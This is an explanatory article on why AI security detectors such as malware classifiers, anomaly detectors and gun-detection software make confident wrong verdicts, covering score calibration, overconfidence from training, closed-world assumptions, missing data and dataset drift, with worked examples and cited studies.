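# Silent errors in AI security systems: why detectors are wrong without knowing it, and what can be done

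## What a silent error is, and how a detector reaches a verdict

AI security systems sort what they examine into threats and non-threats. Malware detectors sort files, gun-detection software sorts camera images, and face recognition systems sort photographs that may show a suspect. Language models now sort program code and alerts from other security tools. Any model that does this sorting is a detector.

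Suppose a malware detector scans a malicious file, gives it a score of 0.02 on a scale where 0 means harmless and 1 means malicious, and lets it through. The log shows the time, the file's name, the score, the verdict "clean" and a scan that finished normally. A harmless file would have left the same entries. This is a silent error, a wrong verdict that nothing the system records or monitors at the time marks as doubtful.

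### From file to verdict

That detector is made up, but real ones have the same parts. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides data on more than 3.2 million files, together with trained malware detectors. Its software first turns each file into features, a fixed list of numbers that describe the file, and the model receives only this list. For a Windows program, the list has 2,568 numbers. They cover the file's size, the frequency of each byte value, matches against 76 text patterns, and details of any digital signature, among other things, and 88 of them record errors and warnings that came up while the software was reading the file's structure. Anything the list leaves out cannot affect the verdict, so a malicious file and a harmless one that yield the same 2,568 numbers get the same score.

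The model then computes the score. Joyce and colleagues used LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees one after another so that each new tree reduces the error left by the earlier ones. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and ends in a number. The model adds up the numbers from all its trees (500 rounds of them in this case) and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Too Sure to Be Safe*, write down the last steps for neural networks that look for anomalies in computer logs, and the notation fits a file detector just as well:

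$$p = \sigma(f(x)), \qquad \hat{y} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{if } p < \tau \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f(x)$ the raw sum, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the squeezing function, $p$ the score, $\tau$ the threshold and $\hat{y}$ the verdict, which is 1 for a threat. A file with a raw sum of −3.9 scores 0.02. With the threshold at 0.5, it gets the verdict "clean", and so does a file that scores 0.49.

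Somebody has to choose the threshold. A lower one catches more malware and also flags more harmless files. Joyce and colleagues report what happens at the threshold where their detector flags 1% of harmless files: it then catches 94.48% of the malicious ones. Their test set holds 303,000 files of each sort, so those two rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Verdict: threat | Verdict: clean |
|---|---|---|
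| Malicious file | 286,300 true positives | 16,700 false negatives (misses) |
| Harmless file | 3,000 false positives (false alarms) | 300,000 true negatives |

Recall is the share of real threats that the detector flags, here 94.48%. Precision is the share of verdicts of a given kind that are correct. About 99% of this detector's alerts and about 95% of its "clean" verdicts are correct, so roughly one in nineteen files it passed was malware. Both precision figures depend on a test set in which half the files are malicious, a far higher base rate than most detectors encounter in practice.

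Filling in such a table requires ground truth, meaning what each file really was, established independently of the detector. To get it, Joyce and colleagues took files newly submitted to VirusTotal, a service that runs each file past about 70 antivirus products, and looked up the results again at least 90 days later. They labeled a file malicious if five or more unrelated products flagged it, and harmless if none did after a re-scan at least 30 days later. They discarded the unclear cases. This method is sensible, but its "truth" is still a later consensus among detectors. Malware that all 70 products still miss enters the benchmark as a harmless file, and a detector that passes it gets credit for a true negative.

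### Faults that announce themselves

Many computing faults are easy to notice because software can compare what happened with a rule somebody wrote beforehand. When a program crashes, the operating system records it. Code that receives text where it needs a number raises an exception, an error message that interrupts the operation. After a download, the computer can recompute the file's checksum, a short number calculated from its contents, and a mismatch shows that the file has changed. A detector in use has no such rule for checking its verdicts, because the rule would have to supply the right answer for a file nobody has seen before, and a rule that could do that would make the detector unnecessary.

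Engineers have long had words for the difference. In 2004 Avizienis et al., in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, called a failure "signaled" when some mechanism that checks the delivered service detects the problem and gives a warning, and "unsignaled" when none does. Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Blindness*, apply these terms to malware detectors built into computer chips. If a hardware fault makes the detector emit something that is not a valid verdict, a simple check around it can catch the malformed output. If the fault turns "malware" into "benign", the output is well formed and the check passes it. Catching that would take the true label of each program, which a monitor in the field does not have. (The older literature has a trap here. Avizienis et al. use "silent failure" for a component that stops delivering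 any output, which is nearly the opposite of what the phrase now means in machine learning.)

The complaint that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" goes back at least to *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which contrasts them with well-designed software that gives a warning when it receives unexpected inputs. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's engineering practice, gives an example from the company's app store. A table of data that fed a model was not updated for six months. Nothing broke, and the loss became apparent only when refreshing the table raised the rate of app installations by 2%.

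Machine learning can also hide a fault that would once have been reported. When a Windows file is so malformed that the parser cannot read it, the EMBER2024 software still extracts the features that do not depend on the file's structure, and the model still returns a score. This is reasonable because many malicious files are malformed, so the parser's warnings are evidence. But the operator no longer sees those warnings, only a score that takes them into account.

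### What makes an error silent

Whether an error is silent depends on more than the model. The model's score may indicate uncertainty, a monitor around the model may react, and a person may discover the error later, but any of these can happen without the others.

With a threshold of 0.5, a miss that scores 0.02 gives no sign of uncertainty, but a miss that scores 0.48 does. The second error is not silent, because the evidence is in the log even if nobody has written a rule to act on it. Many research definitions consider only the score. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023), for instance, counts a failure as silent when the prediction is wrong and its confidence score is high. By that definition, the miss at 0.02 is silent even if a separate tool raised an alarm about the same file a second later. That second tool matters to a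 security team, so the definition of a silent error has to cover the monitors too.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) examines scanners for agent skills, which are add-on packages that extend what an AI agent can do, and compares the scanners' final reports with their intermediate logs. In some misses, the scanner never identified the malicious payload, because it had no rule for the behavior or its rule failed to match. In others, the scanner recorded a finding but did not block the skill. The user gets a malicious skill in both cases, but only the first kind of miss is a silent error. The second can be fixed by acting on the recorded finding.

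Whether an error is silent therefore depends on how the system was set up. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known kind of monitor would have caught if someone had deployed it. Most of the drift, integration and evaluation failures in the paper's collection of incidents are of the second kind.

### Which errors come to light

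Whether a person discovers an error depends heavily on its direction. If a detector scores a harmless installer 0.97 and a malicious file 0.02, nothing in its output shows that either score is wrong. But the installer triggers an alert, which gives an analyst a reason to open the file, while the malicious file triggers none. Li and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in log monitoring. A false alarm takes time to inspect but still puts the case in front of an operator, whereas a missed anomaly bypasses the rest of the pipeline. An alert only helps expose the error if somebody checks it. Where software deletes flagged files automatically, or a tired analyst closes alerts unread, a false positive can stay hidden as long as a missed threat.

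Misses do come to light in other ways, such as later re-scans. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal flagged at first. Re-scans exposed these misses because enough products had since started to flag the files. Before that, anyone who looked up the files would have seen the same wrong result from every product.

Any collection of silent errors omits the ones that nobody has found yet. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an eight-week case study of a single system of language-model agents, notes that it includes only failures that had stopped being silent, so the longest-lasting ones are necessarily missing. Bajaj's finding that 53% of 36 public AI incidents were silent, meaning that they were discovered weeks to months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, has the same limitation. Her cases come from sources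 such as court documents, regulatory filings and published post-mortems. Because all of them had surfaced and few if any concern threat detectors, the percentage is no guide to how often a detector errs silently.

### Measuring how much doubt the errors carry

Human mistakes often come with a warning. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out that people's errors cluster at the edges of what they know, and that someone who gets calculus wrong is also likely to answer "I don't know" to calculus questions. They argue that large language models' errors do not cluster by topic, and that the models express the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. Their essay is mostly about chatbots and offers no measurements of security detectors, so whether the claim holds for detectors has to be tested separately.

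Two simple measures help. Both use confidence, the probability of being right that a system attaches to its verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, and if one reads the score as a probability, confidence equals the score for a "threat" verdict and 1 minus the score for a "clean" one. The file at 0.02 thus passes with a confidence of 0.98. (Whether scores deserve that reading is a matter of calibration.) Here are ten invented files:

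| File | Ground truth | Score | Verdict | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | malicious | 0.99 | threat | 0.99 | true positive |
| 2 | malicious | 0.95 | threat | 0.95 | true positive |
| 3 | malicious | 0.90 | threat | 0.90 | true positive |
| 4 | malicious | 0.12 | clean | 0.88 | false negative |
| 5 | malicious | 0.02 | clean | 0.98 | false negative |
| 6 | harmless | 0.62 | threat | 0.62 | false positive |
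| 7 | harmless | 0.30 | clean | 0.70 | true negative |
| 8 | harmless | 0.10 | clean | 0.90 | true negative |
| 9 | harmless | 0.05 | clean | 0.95 | true negative |
| 10 | harmless | 0.03 | clean | 0.97 | true negative |

The detector catches three of five malicious files, and three of its four alerts are right. It makes three errors, on files 4, 5 and 6.

The silent failure rate, as Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, define it, is the share of errors that the model makes with a confidence of at least 0.8. If $E$ is the set of errors and $C$ the set of high-confidence verdicts, then

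$$\text{SFR} = \frac{|C \cap E|}{|E|} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 67\%.$$

Confidence on error, which Li and colleagues use, is the average confidence $c_i$ over the errors:

$$\text{CoE} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} c_i = \frac{0.88 + 0.98 + 0.62}{3} \approx 0.83.$$

The seven correct verdicts have an average confidence of 0.91, so confidence alone would give an operator at best a weak hint about which verdicts to distrust.

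The silent failure rate depends on the cutoff. For these files, it drops to one error in three at a cutoff of 0.9 and rises to all three at 0.6. Neither measure reflects how many errors there are. A detector that errs once in a million files, with a confidence of 0.99, has a silent failure rate of 100%. Both measures need ground truth, so a team can compute them on a labelled test set or long after the event, but not as the detector gives its verdicts. Both measure only the model, so an error still counts against it even if another monitor caught that error at once.

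Li and colleagues also computed confidence on error separately for misses and false alarms, using five detectors and the logs of one supercomputer. Confidence was often above 0.9 for missed anomalies but much closer to the uncertain middle for false alarms. The scores therefore gave some sign of error, and Schneier and Sanders's claim is too sweeping for detectors like these. But the sign was clearest for false alarms, which an operator would have had reason to look at anyway. These were also system anomalies rather than attacks, so the result may not carry over to security.

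## Why a wrong verdict can carry high confidence

A malicious file that scores 0.02 passes with an apparent confidence of 0.98. This can happen even with an intact, well-trained model, partly because of the formula that turns raw sums into scores and partly because of what training does to those sums.

### What the score measures

The sigmoid function turns a raw sum of 0 into a score of 0.5, a sum of 2 into 0.88 and a sum of −2 into 0.12. What the raw sum stands for is easiest to see in a linear detector, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. With the threshold at 0.5, the inputs whose sum is exactly zero form the boundary between the two verdicts. For any input $x$,

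$$f(x) = w \cdot x = \lVert w \rVert \, d(x),$$

where $w$ is the list of weights, $\lVert w \rVert$ its overall size, and $d(x)$ the distance of the input from the boundary, counted as negative on the "clean" side.

If an input has a raw sum of 2, multiplying all its features by ten puts it ten times as far from the boundary and raises the sum to 20 and the score to 0.999999998. The confidence rises even if the training data contains nothing remotely like the new input, because the score depends only on the distance from the boundary and the size of the weights, not on whether the input is familiar or the verdict is correct.

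Models with more than two classes use the softmax function, which computes the probability of class $k$ from the raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose camera software sorts objects into handguns, phones and umbrellas, and an object gets the raw scores 2, 0 and −1. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Multiplying the raw scores by ten raises the probability of "handgun" to 0.999999998. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so −98, −100 and −101 give the same probabilities as 2, 0 and −1. Even if an object matched all three classes very badly, the output would not show it.

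In decision trees, like those in the malware detector of Joyce and colleagues, the score cannot keep rising with distance, because a tree's output stops changing beyond its last cut-off. But an unfamiliar file still lands on a branch of every tree and gets the number assigned to that branch in training. If new malware gets the same results on the trees' yes-or-no tests as thousands of harmless installers, it gets their low score.

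### How training pushes confidence up

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the correct labels. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. This loss reaches zero only at $p = 1$, which no finite raw sum can produce. A model that already classifies every training example correctly can therefore lower its loss further by enlarging its weights, without changing any verdict.

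Suppose a linear detector is trained on two files, a malicious one with a raw sum of 2 and a harmless one with a raw sum of −2. A third file, malicious but absent from the training data, gets a raw sum of −1.5, so the detector misses it.

| Weights multiplied by | Confidence on the training files | Loss per training file | Confidence in the wrong verdict | Loss on the missed file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
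| 1 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.818 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.953 | 3.05 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.998 | 6.00 |

The detector in the last row scores best of the three on the only measure that training uses, but it also assigns near-certainty to its wrong verdict.

For linear models, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this growth has no end. They assume that some boundary separates the training classes perfectly and that nothing in the training penalizes large weights. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, the standard method of making small repeated corrections, the weights are

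$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is a fixed vector that defines the boundary with the widest margin and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The training examples closest to the boundary then have raw sums of about $\log t$, so the doubt left on them, $1 - p$, shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent account of deep learning theory, describes the late stage of such training as mostly a growth in the size of the weights, while their direction slowly settles. The direction determines the verdicts and the size determines the confidence.

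*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect in a deep network, which is not linear. The team trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, for 350 passes through CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After the 150th pass, the average loss on test images rose. Misclassified images accounted for the whole increase, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The network's probabilities became more concentrated on one class for both groups, so it grew more confident in its wrong answers. When the team chose the stage of training at which confidence best matched accuracy, the network made significantly more errors. A developer who wants the most accurate detector therefore has a reason to keep training into the overconfident stage. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*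 (2017) had already given the general explanation, that overfitting can increase a network's loss on new data without reducing its accuracy.

Recent networks still give confidence scores near the maximum. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting models from being copied through their outputs, reports a median confidence above 0.99999 on the CIFAR-10 evaluation images. Good networks classify the great majority of those images correctly, which makes such a high median less alarming. Confidence still varies between inputs even in these models, since 2.4% to 13.4% of inputs, depending on the dataset, lay close to the point where the verdict would change.

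### A verdict for every input

If someone carries a cordless drill past the camera with three classes, the probabilities of "handgun", "phone" and "umbrella" still add up to 1, so the software has to assign the drill to one of these classes. This is the closed-world assumption, that every input belongs to one of the classes in the training data.

A malware detector can have this problem even though every file is either malicious or harmless. In practice, it labels a file malicious when the file is closer to the malware in its training data than to the harmless files there, and a new kind of attack may be closer to the harmless files.

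Sommer and Paxson made this argument about network intrusion detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), to explain why detectors based on machine learning were popular in research but rare in operation. Machine learning, they argued, is good at finding things similar to known examples. It suits spam filtering because mail providers can collect plenty of both spam and legitimate mail. Intrusion detectors, however, are often supposed to find new kinds of attack, for which no examples exist. Training on normal traffic alone doesn't solve this, because treating everything else as an attack makes sense only if the training data cover all normal activity, and network traffic is too varied for that.

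The argument applies most strongly to new attacks. Joyce and colleagues' detector caught most of the malicious files in its test set, evidently because those files resembled the training malware closely enough. It gave the files it missed an ordinary verdict too, because a closed-world model can give no other kind.

### Two experiments with unfamiliar images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) tested how confident two image networks could be about inputs that belong to none of their classes. LeNet recognized handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94%, and AlexNet sorted photographs into 1,000 classes with an error rate of 42.6%. A search program repeatedly picked an image, changed it at random and ran the result through the network. It kept the new image if the network's confidence in some class was higher than for any earlier image.

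For the digits, the search took fewer than 50 rounds to produce images that looked like television static but that LeNet classified as a digit with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only about 22%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. A second version of the search produced regular patterns, and AlexNet's median confidence in these reached 88% after 5,000 rounds, similar to its confidence in real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognizable pictures, but many of the patterns contained a distinctive detail of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, without the object itself.

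Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this with an extra class for "none of these", adding the fooling images to the training data under that label. It didn't help with the digits, where the search still found new images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. With photographs, the median confidence fell from 88% to 12%. The researchers suspect that the patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. An extra class evidently works when the unfamiliar inputs have something in common that the model can learn, but a security team cannot count on that for attacks nobody has seen.

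These images came from a search for high confidence, so the experiment shows that such inputs exist and says little about how often a camera would meet one by chance. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, gave a more general result. It covers networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The proof has three steps:

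1. Start from almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and never leaves it.
2. Inside that region, the raw scores grow in a straight line with $\alpha$. Unless two classes have identical coefficients, one class grows faster than all the others.
3. The gap between that class and the rest therefore grows without limit, and softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 1.

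The theorem assumes that no region gives two classes identical coefficients, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. It also assumes that inputs can grow without bound, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. It could matter more for features such as file sizes or byte counts, unless the software rescales or caps them. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common way to reduce confidence, does not prevent the effect, because the gap between them keeps growing. The effect does not occur in radial basis function networks, whose raw scores fade with distance from the training examples. Hein and colleagues proved that the probabilities in these networks approach an even split over the classes.

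Hein and colleagues then tested real networks, all trained with a penalty on large weights that is known to reduce overconfidence. The second and third columns below give the mean confidence on ordinary test images and on smoothed random noise. The fourth gives the share of noise images that pass a confidence cutoff set so that 95% of test images pass. The last gives the median factor by which they had to multiply random noise before the network was 99.9% confident.

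| Training images | Confidence, test images | Confidence, noise | Noise passing the cutoff | Factor for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.991 | 0.463 | 0% | 1.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.980 | 0.720 | 32.5% | 28.1 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.949 | 0.825 | 81.8% | 8.1 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.751 | 0.614 | 92.8% | 9.9 |

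The digit network's low confidence was a clear sign that the noise was unfamiliar, at least until the noise was scaled up. The two photograph networks gave almost no such sign. Real images from the wrong dataset caused the same problem. When Hein and colleagues showed house numbers to the CIFAR-10 network, 78.3% of them passed the cutoff. The value of low confidence as a warning therefore depends heavily on the model and the input.

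### Newer architectures

Both experiments used convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in an image. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others. That computation is not linear within regions, so Hein and colleagues' theorem does not cover vision transformers. They might still show the same behavior for other reasons.

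Recent evidence points to a partial improvement. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work which found vision transformers inherently better calibrated than convolutional networks. That finding concerns how well confidence matches accuracy on labeled images, and a well-calibrated model can still be confident about unfamiliar ones. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) measured how far the output probabilities of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 lay from the typical output for each class. Correctly classified familiar images clustered tightly, while unfamiliar ones tended to lie farther out. This distance can help identify unfamiliar images, but some still fall among the familiar ones.

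Those leftovers are what *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes in standard models: a long tail of overconfident predictions, even on inputs that clearly belong to none of the classes. The paper's own training method reduced the tail, including on models trained with ImageNet, the large photograph collection that AlexNet used. All of these results are for photographs. They make it plausible that current malware and intrusion detectors have a similar tail, without showing how long it is. (Large language models express confidence in other ways and need separate tests.)

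### Two kinds of doubt

Nguyen and colleagues explain their result by pointing out that a classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of class $y$ given the input $x$, but not $p(x)$, the probability of the input itself. The region that a classifier assigns to a class can be far larger than the part of it that contains training examples, and the classifier's confidence is high deep inside the empty part.

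A single score cannot distinguish between two reasons for doubt. The evidence may be ambiguous because harmless and malicious files share the same features, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Or the system may not have been trained on similar files, which is called epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a careful analyst starts with no idea what share of some type of file is malicious, and treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After checking $n$ such files and finding $m$ of them malicious, the analyst's probability that the next one is malicious is

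$$\frac{m+1}{n+2}.$$

This gives a probability of 0.5 both for a type with 1,000 known files, 500 of them malicious, and for a type with no known files. If one more file of each type turns out to be malicious, the first probability moves to 0.5005 and the second to 0.67. An analyst can't tell from the 0.5 alone how much evidence it is based on.

Ambiguous files and unfamiliar files need different remedies. More examples won't resolve a file's ambiguity, but running it in an isolated machine and watching what it does might. For an unfamiliar file, labeled examples of the same type would help. Rabanser's (2025) thesis on models that may decline to answer, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, makes a related distinction between noise that no model could remove and error that comes from a particular model's limits. Additional or repeated labels reduce the effect of the noise, while a larger model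 reduces the error from the model's limits.

Training can teach a model to give ambiguous files intermediate scores. If files with identical features carry opposite labels in the training data, cross-entropy is lowest when their score equals the share that is malicious. This keeps the weights from growing indefinitely, because pushing the score towards 0 or 1 would raise the loss on the files with the other label. Training has no comparable effect when the model lacks knowledge of a kind of file, because the loss is computed only on the training examples and does not directly constrain the score for other files.

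Discarding unclear files before training, as Joyce and colleagues did, makes the labels cleaner but removes many of the cases that could have taught a detector to score near the middle. The usual methods for correcting confidence don't account for ambiguity either because, as *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* points out, they assume that each example has exactly one right label. According to Rabanser, researchers have found softmax confidence too high on both ambiguous and unrecognizable inputs.

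### When an attack looks normal

Measuring an input's familiarity directly may not make up for a classifier that ignores it. Nguyen and colleagues suggested a possible defense that uses models to estimate $p(x)$, the probability of an input, so that every verdict on an unusual input can be distrusted. Hein and colleagues cite later studies in which such models also gave high probability to inputs from outside their training data.

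Many security products already work this way. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like on a network or computer and flags what departs from it. It needs no examples of attacks, which seems to make it suitable for detecting new ones. But its score measures how unusual an event is, while the security team wants to know whether the event is harmful.

Suppose an employee opens an average of 200 documents a day, with a standard deviation of 50, and the detector flags any day more than three standard deviations from the average. An attacker with the employee's password copies 210 documents during office hours. That is only 0.2 standard deviations above average, so the day looks typical and the detector does not flag it. The next week the employee moves 600 documents to a new folder. That is eight standard deviations above average, so it sets off an alarm.

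The detector measured both days correctly. Its error on the first day was the same kind as a classifier's confident miss, because the attack lay far from the boundary on the "normal" side. The more closely an attacker imitates the employee, the farther the attack lies from the boundary. More data on the employee's habits would only make the estimate of a normal day more precise. To catch this attack, the detector would need a feature that differs between the attacker and the employee, such as the computer used to log in.

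## How missing data, drift and evasion cause unnoticed errors

A detector with the right features will still miss an attack if the login records that would reveal it never arrive. Such errors can begin long after a detector has passed its tests, even if the model hasn't changed. The detector's data may stop arriving or stop resembling the training data, and attackers may learn what it lets through.

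### Missing data

Suppose a rule raises an alert when an account has more than 20 failed logins in an hour. If the program that forwards the login records stops, the rule counts zero failures, just as it would in a quiet hour, and raises no alert. An operator could tell the two cases apart only if the system also reported how many records it had examined. Partial loss is harder to spot because the records that still arrive make the log look normal. If half the records of an attacker's 30 failed logins go missing, the rule counts 15 and raises no alert.

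Microsoft lost part of its customers' security logs for more than two weeks in September 2024. The company attributed the loss to a bug in the internal programs that upload log data, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Microsoft noticed the problem after three days but needed two more weeks for a partial workaround, and it cannot recover some of the data. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the loss affected Entra, which manages sign-ins, and Sentinel, which searches logs for attacks. Business Insider noted that Microsoft and its customers may have missed intrusions as a result. Any such intrusions are hard to count because the records that would show them are missing.

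Sometimes only one field is missing. Many models need a number in every field, so the software fills the gap with a default. Suppose an email filter checks a phishing message. A lookup that lists the sender as a known source of spam adds 4 points, and the other fields add up to −2.5, for a total of 1.5. This gives the message a score of 0.82, and the filter blocks it. If the lookup fails and the software enters zero, the total drops to −2.5 and the score to 0.08, so the message passes. The filter's apparent confidence that the message is safe is 0.92, higher than the 0.82 behind the correct verdict, although it had less evidence.

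Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, described one case after its outage of November 18 (Cloudflare, 2025). One of its models scores web requests to distinguish bots from people. A faulty database query caused the file listing the model's features to exceed its limit of 200 features. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed and returned error pages, and an automated test detected the problem within three minutes. The older version showed no errors and gave every request a score of zero. Customers' rules evidently treated a low score as a sign of a bot, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away many human visitors.

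The same outage cut Cloudflare's email security service off from a source of sender reputation data. This made spam detection less accurate and kept some detections from triggering, although the company saw no critical effect on customers. Whether a system blocks or allows by default when data is missing therefore affects how likely people are to notice the error. People locked out of a website are likely to complain, but someone who receives an extra spam message has little reason to suspect a failed lookup.

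With language models, the whole verdict can be missing. *The Day My AI SOC Went Quiet*, by the engineer vinayvobbili, describes a system that examines security alerts and posts its verdict on each one to a chat room. When the computer running the main model failed, the software switched to a backup model, as designed. The backup answered every request with the HTTP success code but returned an empty form where the verdict should have been "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious". The program posted only when the verdict field was filled, so it finished processing each alert and posted nothing.

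Every dashboard showed a healthy system. After most of an hour without cards, a colleague asked whether the bot was having a slow day. The engineer spent about twenty minutes checking the chat connection before finding the cause, then changed the program to count an empty verdict as an error. This is one person's account of one system, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. The error would have been harder to notice if the software had filled the empty field with "benign", because the cards would have kept coming and the colleague would have had no reason to ask.

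### Three ways the data can change

A detector that receives all its data can still fail because the data has changed. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) defines concept drift as a change over time in the relation between the input and the target, here a file's features and whether it is malicious. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi et al., 2018) uses the term more broadly, for any difference between the distributions of incoming and training data. This includes changes in the mix of inputs, $p(x)$; the base rate of threats, $p(y)$; and the probability that a given input is a threat, $p(y \mid x)$.

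The mix of inputs changes when malware authors release new malware families and when ordinary developers adopt new tools. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) lists changes in harmless software as one cause of drift, along with attackers' adaptation and fragile features. An update to a harmless app can therefore cause a false positive with no attacker involved.

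The base rate is uncertain even at a single point in time. Pendlebury and colleagues collected estimates of the malicious share of Android apps that range from 6% to 18.8%. If a file's features are equally common in malware and harmless software, the correct probability that it is malicious is 0.5 when half of all files are malicious and 0.1 when a tenth are. A detector trained on a half-and-half mix gives 0.5 in both settings, because nothing in the file reflects the base rate.

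The meaning of the classes can change too. In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the earlier study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) note that antivirus products apply different criteria for what is malicious. They counted an app as malware if at least four products on VirusTotal flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they left out the apps in between, about 9% of the collection. If a company decides that intrusive advertising software now counts as malware, many of its detector's "clean" verdicts immediately become wrong. The files and scores stay the same, so a monitor that watches only inputs and scores cannot detect the change.

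### Malware tests that mix past and future

Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much drift ordinary tests had concealed. They assembled 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and used them to test two well-known detectors. DREBIN uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid uses the order in which an app calls Android's functions. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ and is high only if both are:

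$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The usual test at the time was to shuffle all the apps, train on nine tenths, test on the remaining tenth, and repeat until every tenth had been tested. Shuffling lets a detector train on apps newer than those it is tested on. Malware also comes in families of similar programs, so after shuffling, the training set probably contains at least one member of every family in the test set. A detector in use can't have been trained on next year's families. For a realistic test, Pendlebury and colleagues trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016.

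| Share of malware in training and test sets | Time order | F1, DREBIN | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10% | past to future | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 90% | mixed | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 90% | past to future | 0.94 | 0.96 |

At the realistic share of malware, DREBIN's F1 score fell by more than a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. When 90% of the apps are malware, the loss almost disappears, but only because the test is too easy. A program that flags every app would have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.947.

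Another mistake is to collect harmless and malicious apps from different years. The detector may then learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by whether they use Android functions that did not exist when the older ones were written.

Kan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. DREBIN's F1 score fell from 0.85 in the shuffled test to 0.47 in the realistic one. The score of DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, fell from 0.84 to 0.36. In the earlier study the neural network had held up best over the two test years, but in this one its score fell further than DREBIN's.

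Drift is slower in some other fields. Kan and colleagues found it less pronounced for Windows programs and PDF files. *AsmRAG (2026)* reports that the F1 score of an EMBER-based detector for Windows files fell from 0.948 on files from mid-2023 to 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024. Results also differ among Android datasets. Herzog and colleagues retrained ten detectors every month with up to 400 newly labeled apps, and on data from 2021 to 2024 the monthly F1 score still declined for all of them. On two other collections, the detectors they tested showed no such decline. A team therefore can't assume that its own detector will decay at the rate measured on somebody else's dataset.

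Measuring a detector's performance is slow because an F1 score requires ground-truth labels. Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier work which found that antivirus verdicts on an app take about a year to settle. A team that waits for settled labels can therefore measure only how well its detector worked about a year earlier.

### When the model underneath changes

In some detectors, a language model turns text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and a small classifier sorts the embeddings. If the developer updates the language model but not the classifier, the same text produces different numbers.

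Sahoo and colleagues simulated this with a classifier for toxic comments. They used 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments. They measured the result by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the share of all pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment in which the toxic one gets the higher score:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|T|\,|H|}\sum_{i \in T}\sum_{j \in H} \mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

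Here $T$ is the set of toxic comments, $H$ is the set of harmless ones and $s$ is the score. An AUC of 1 means that every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, and random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. AUC does not involve a threshold.

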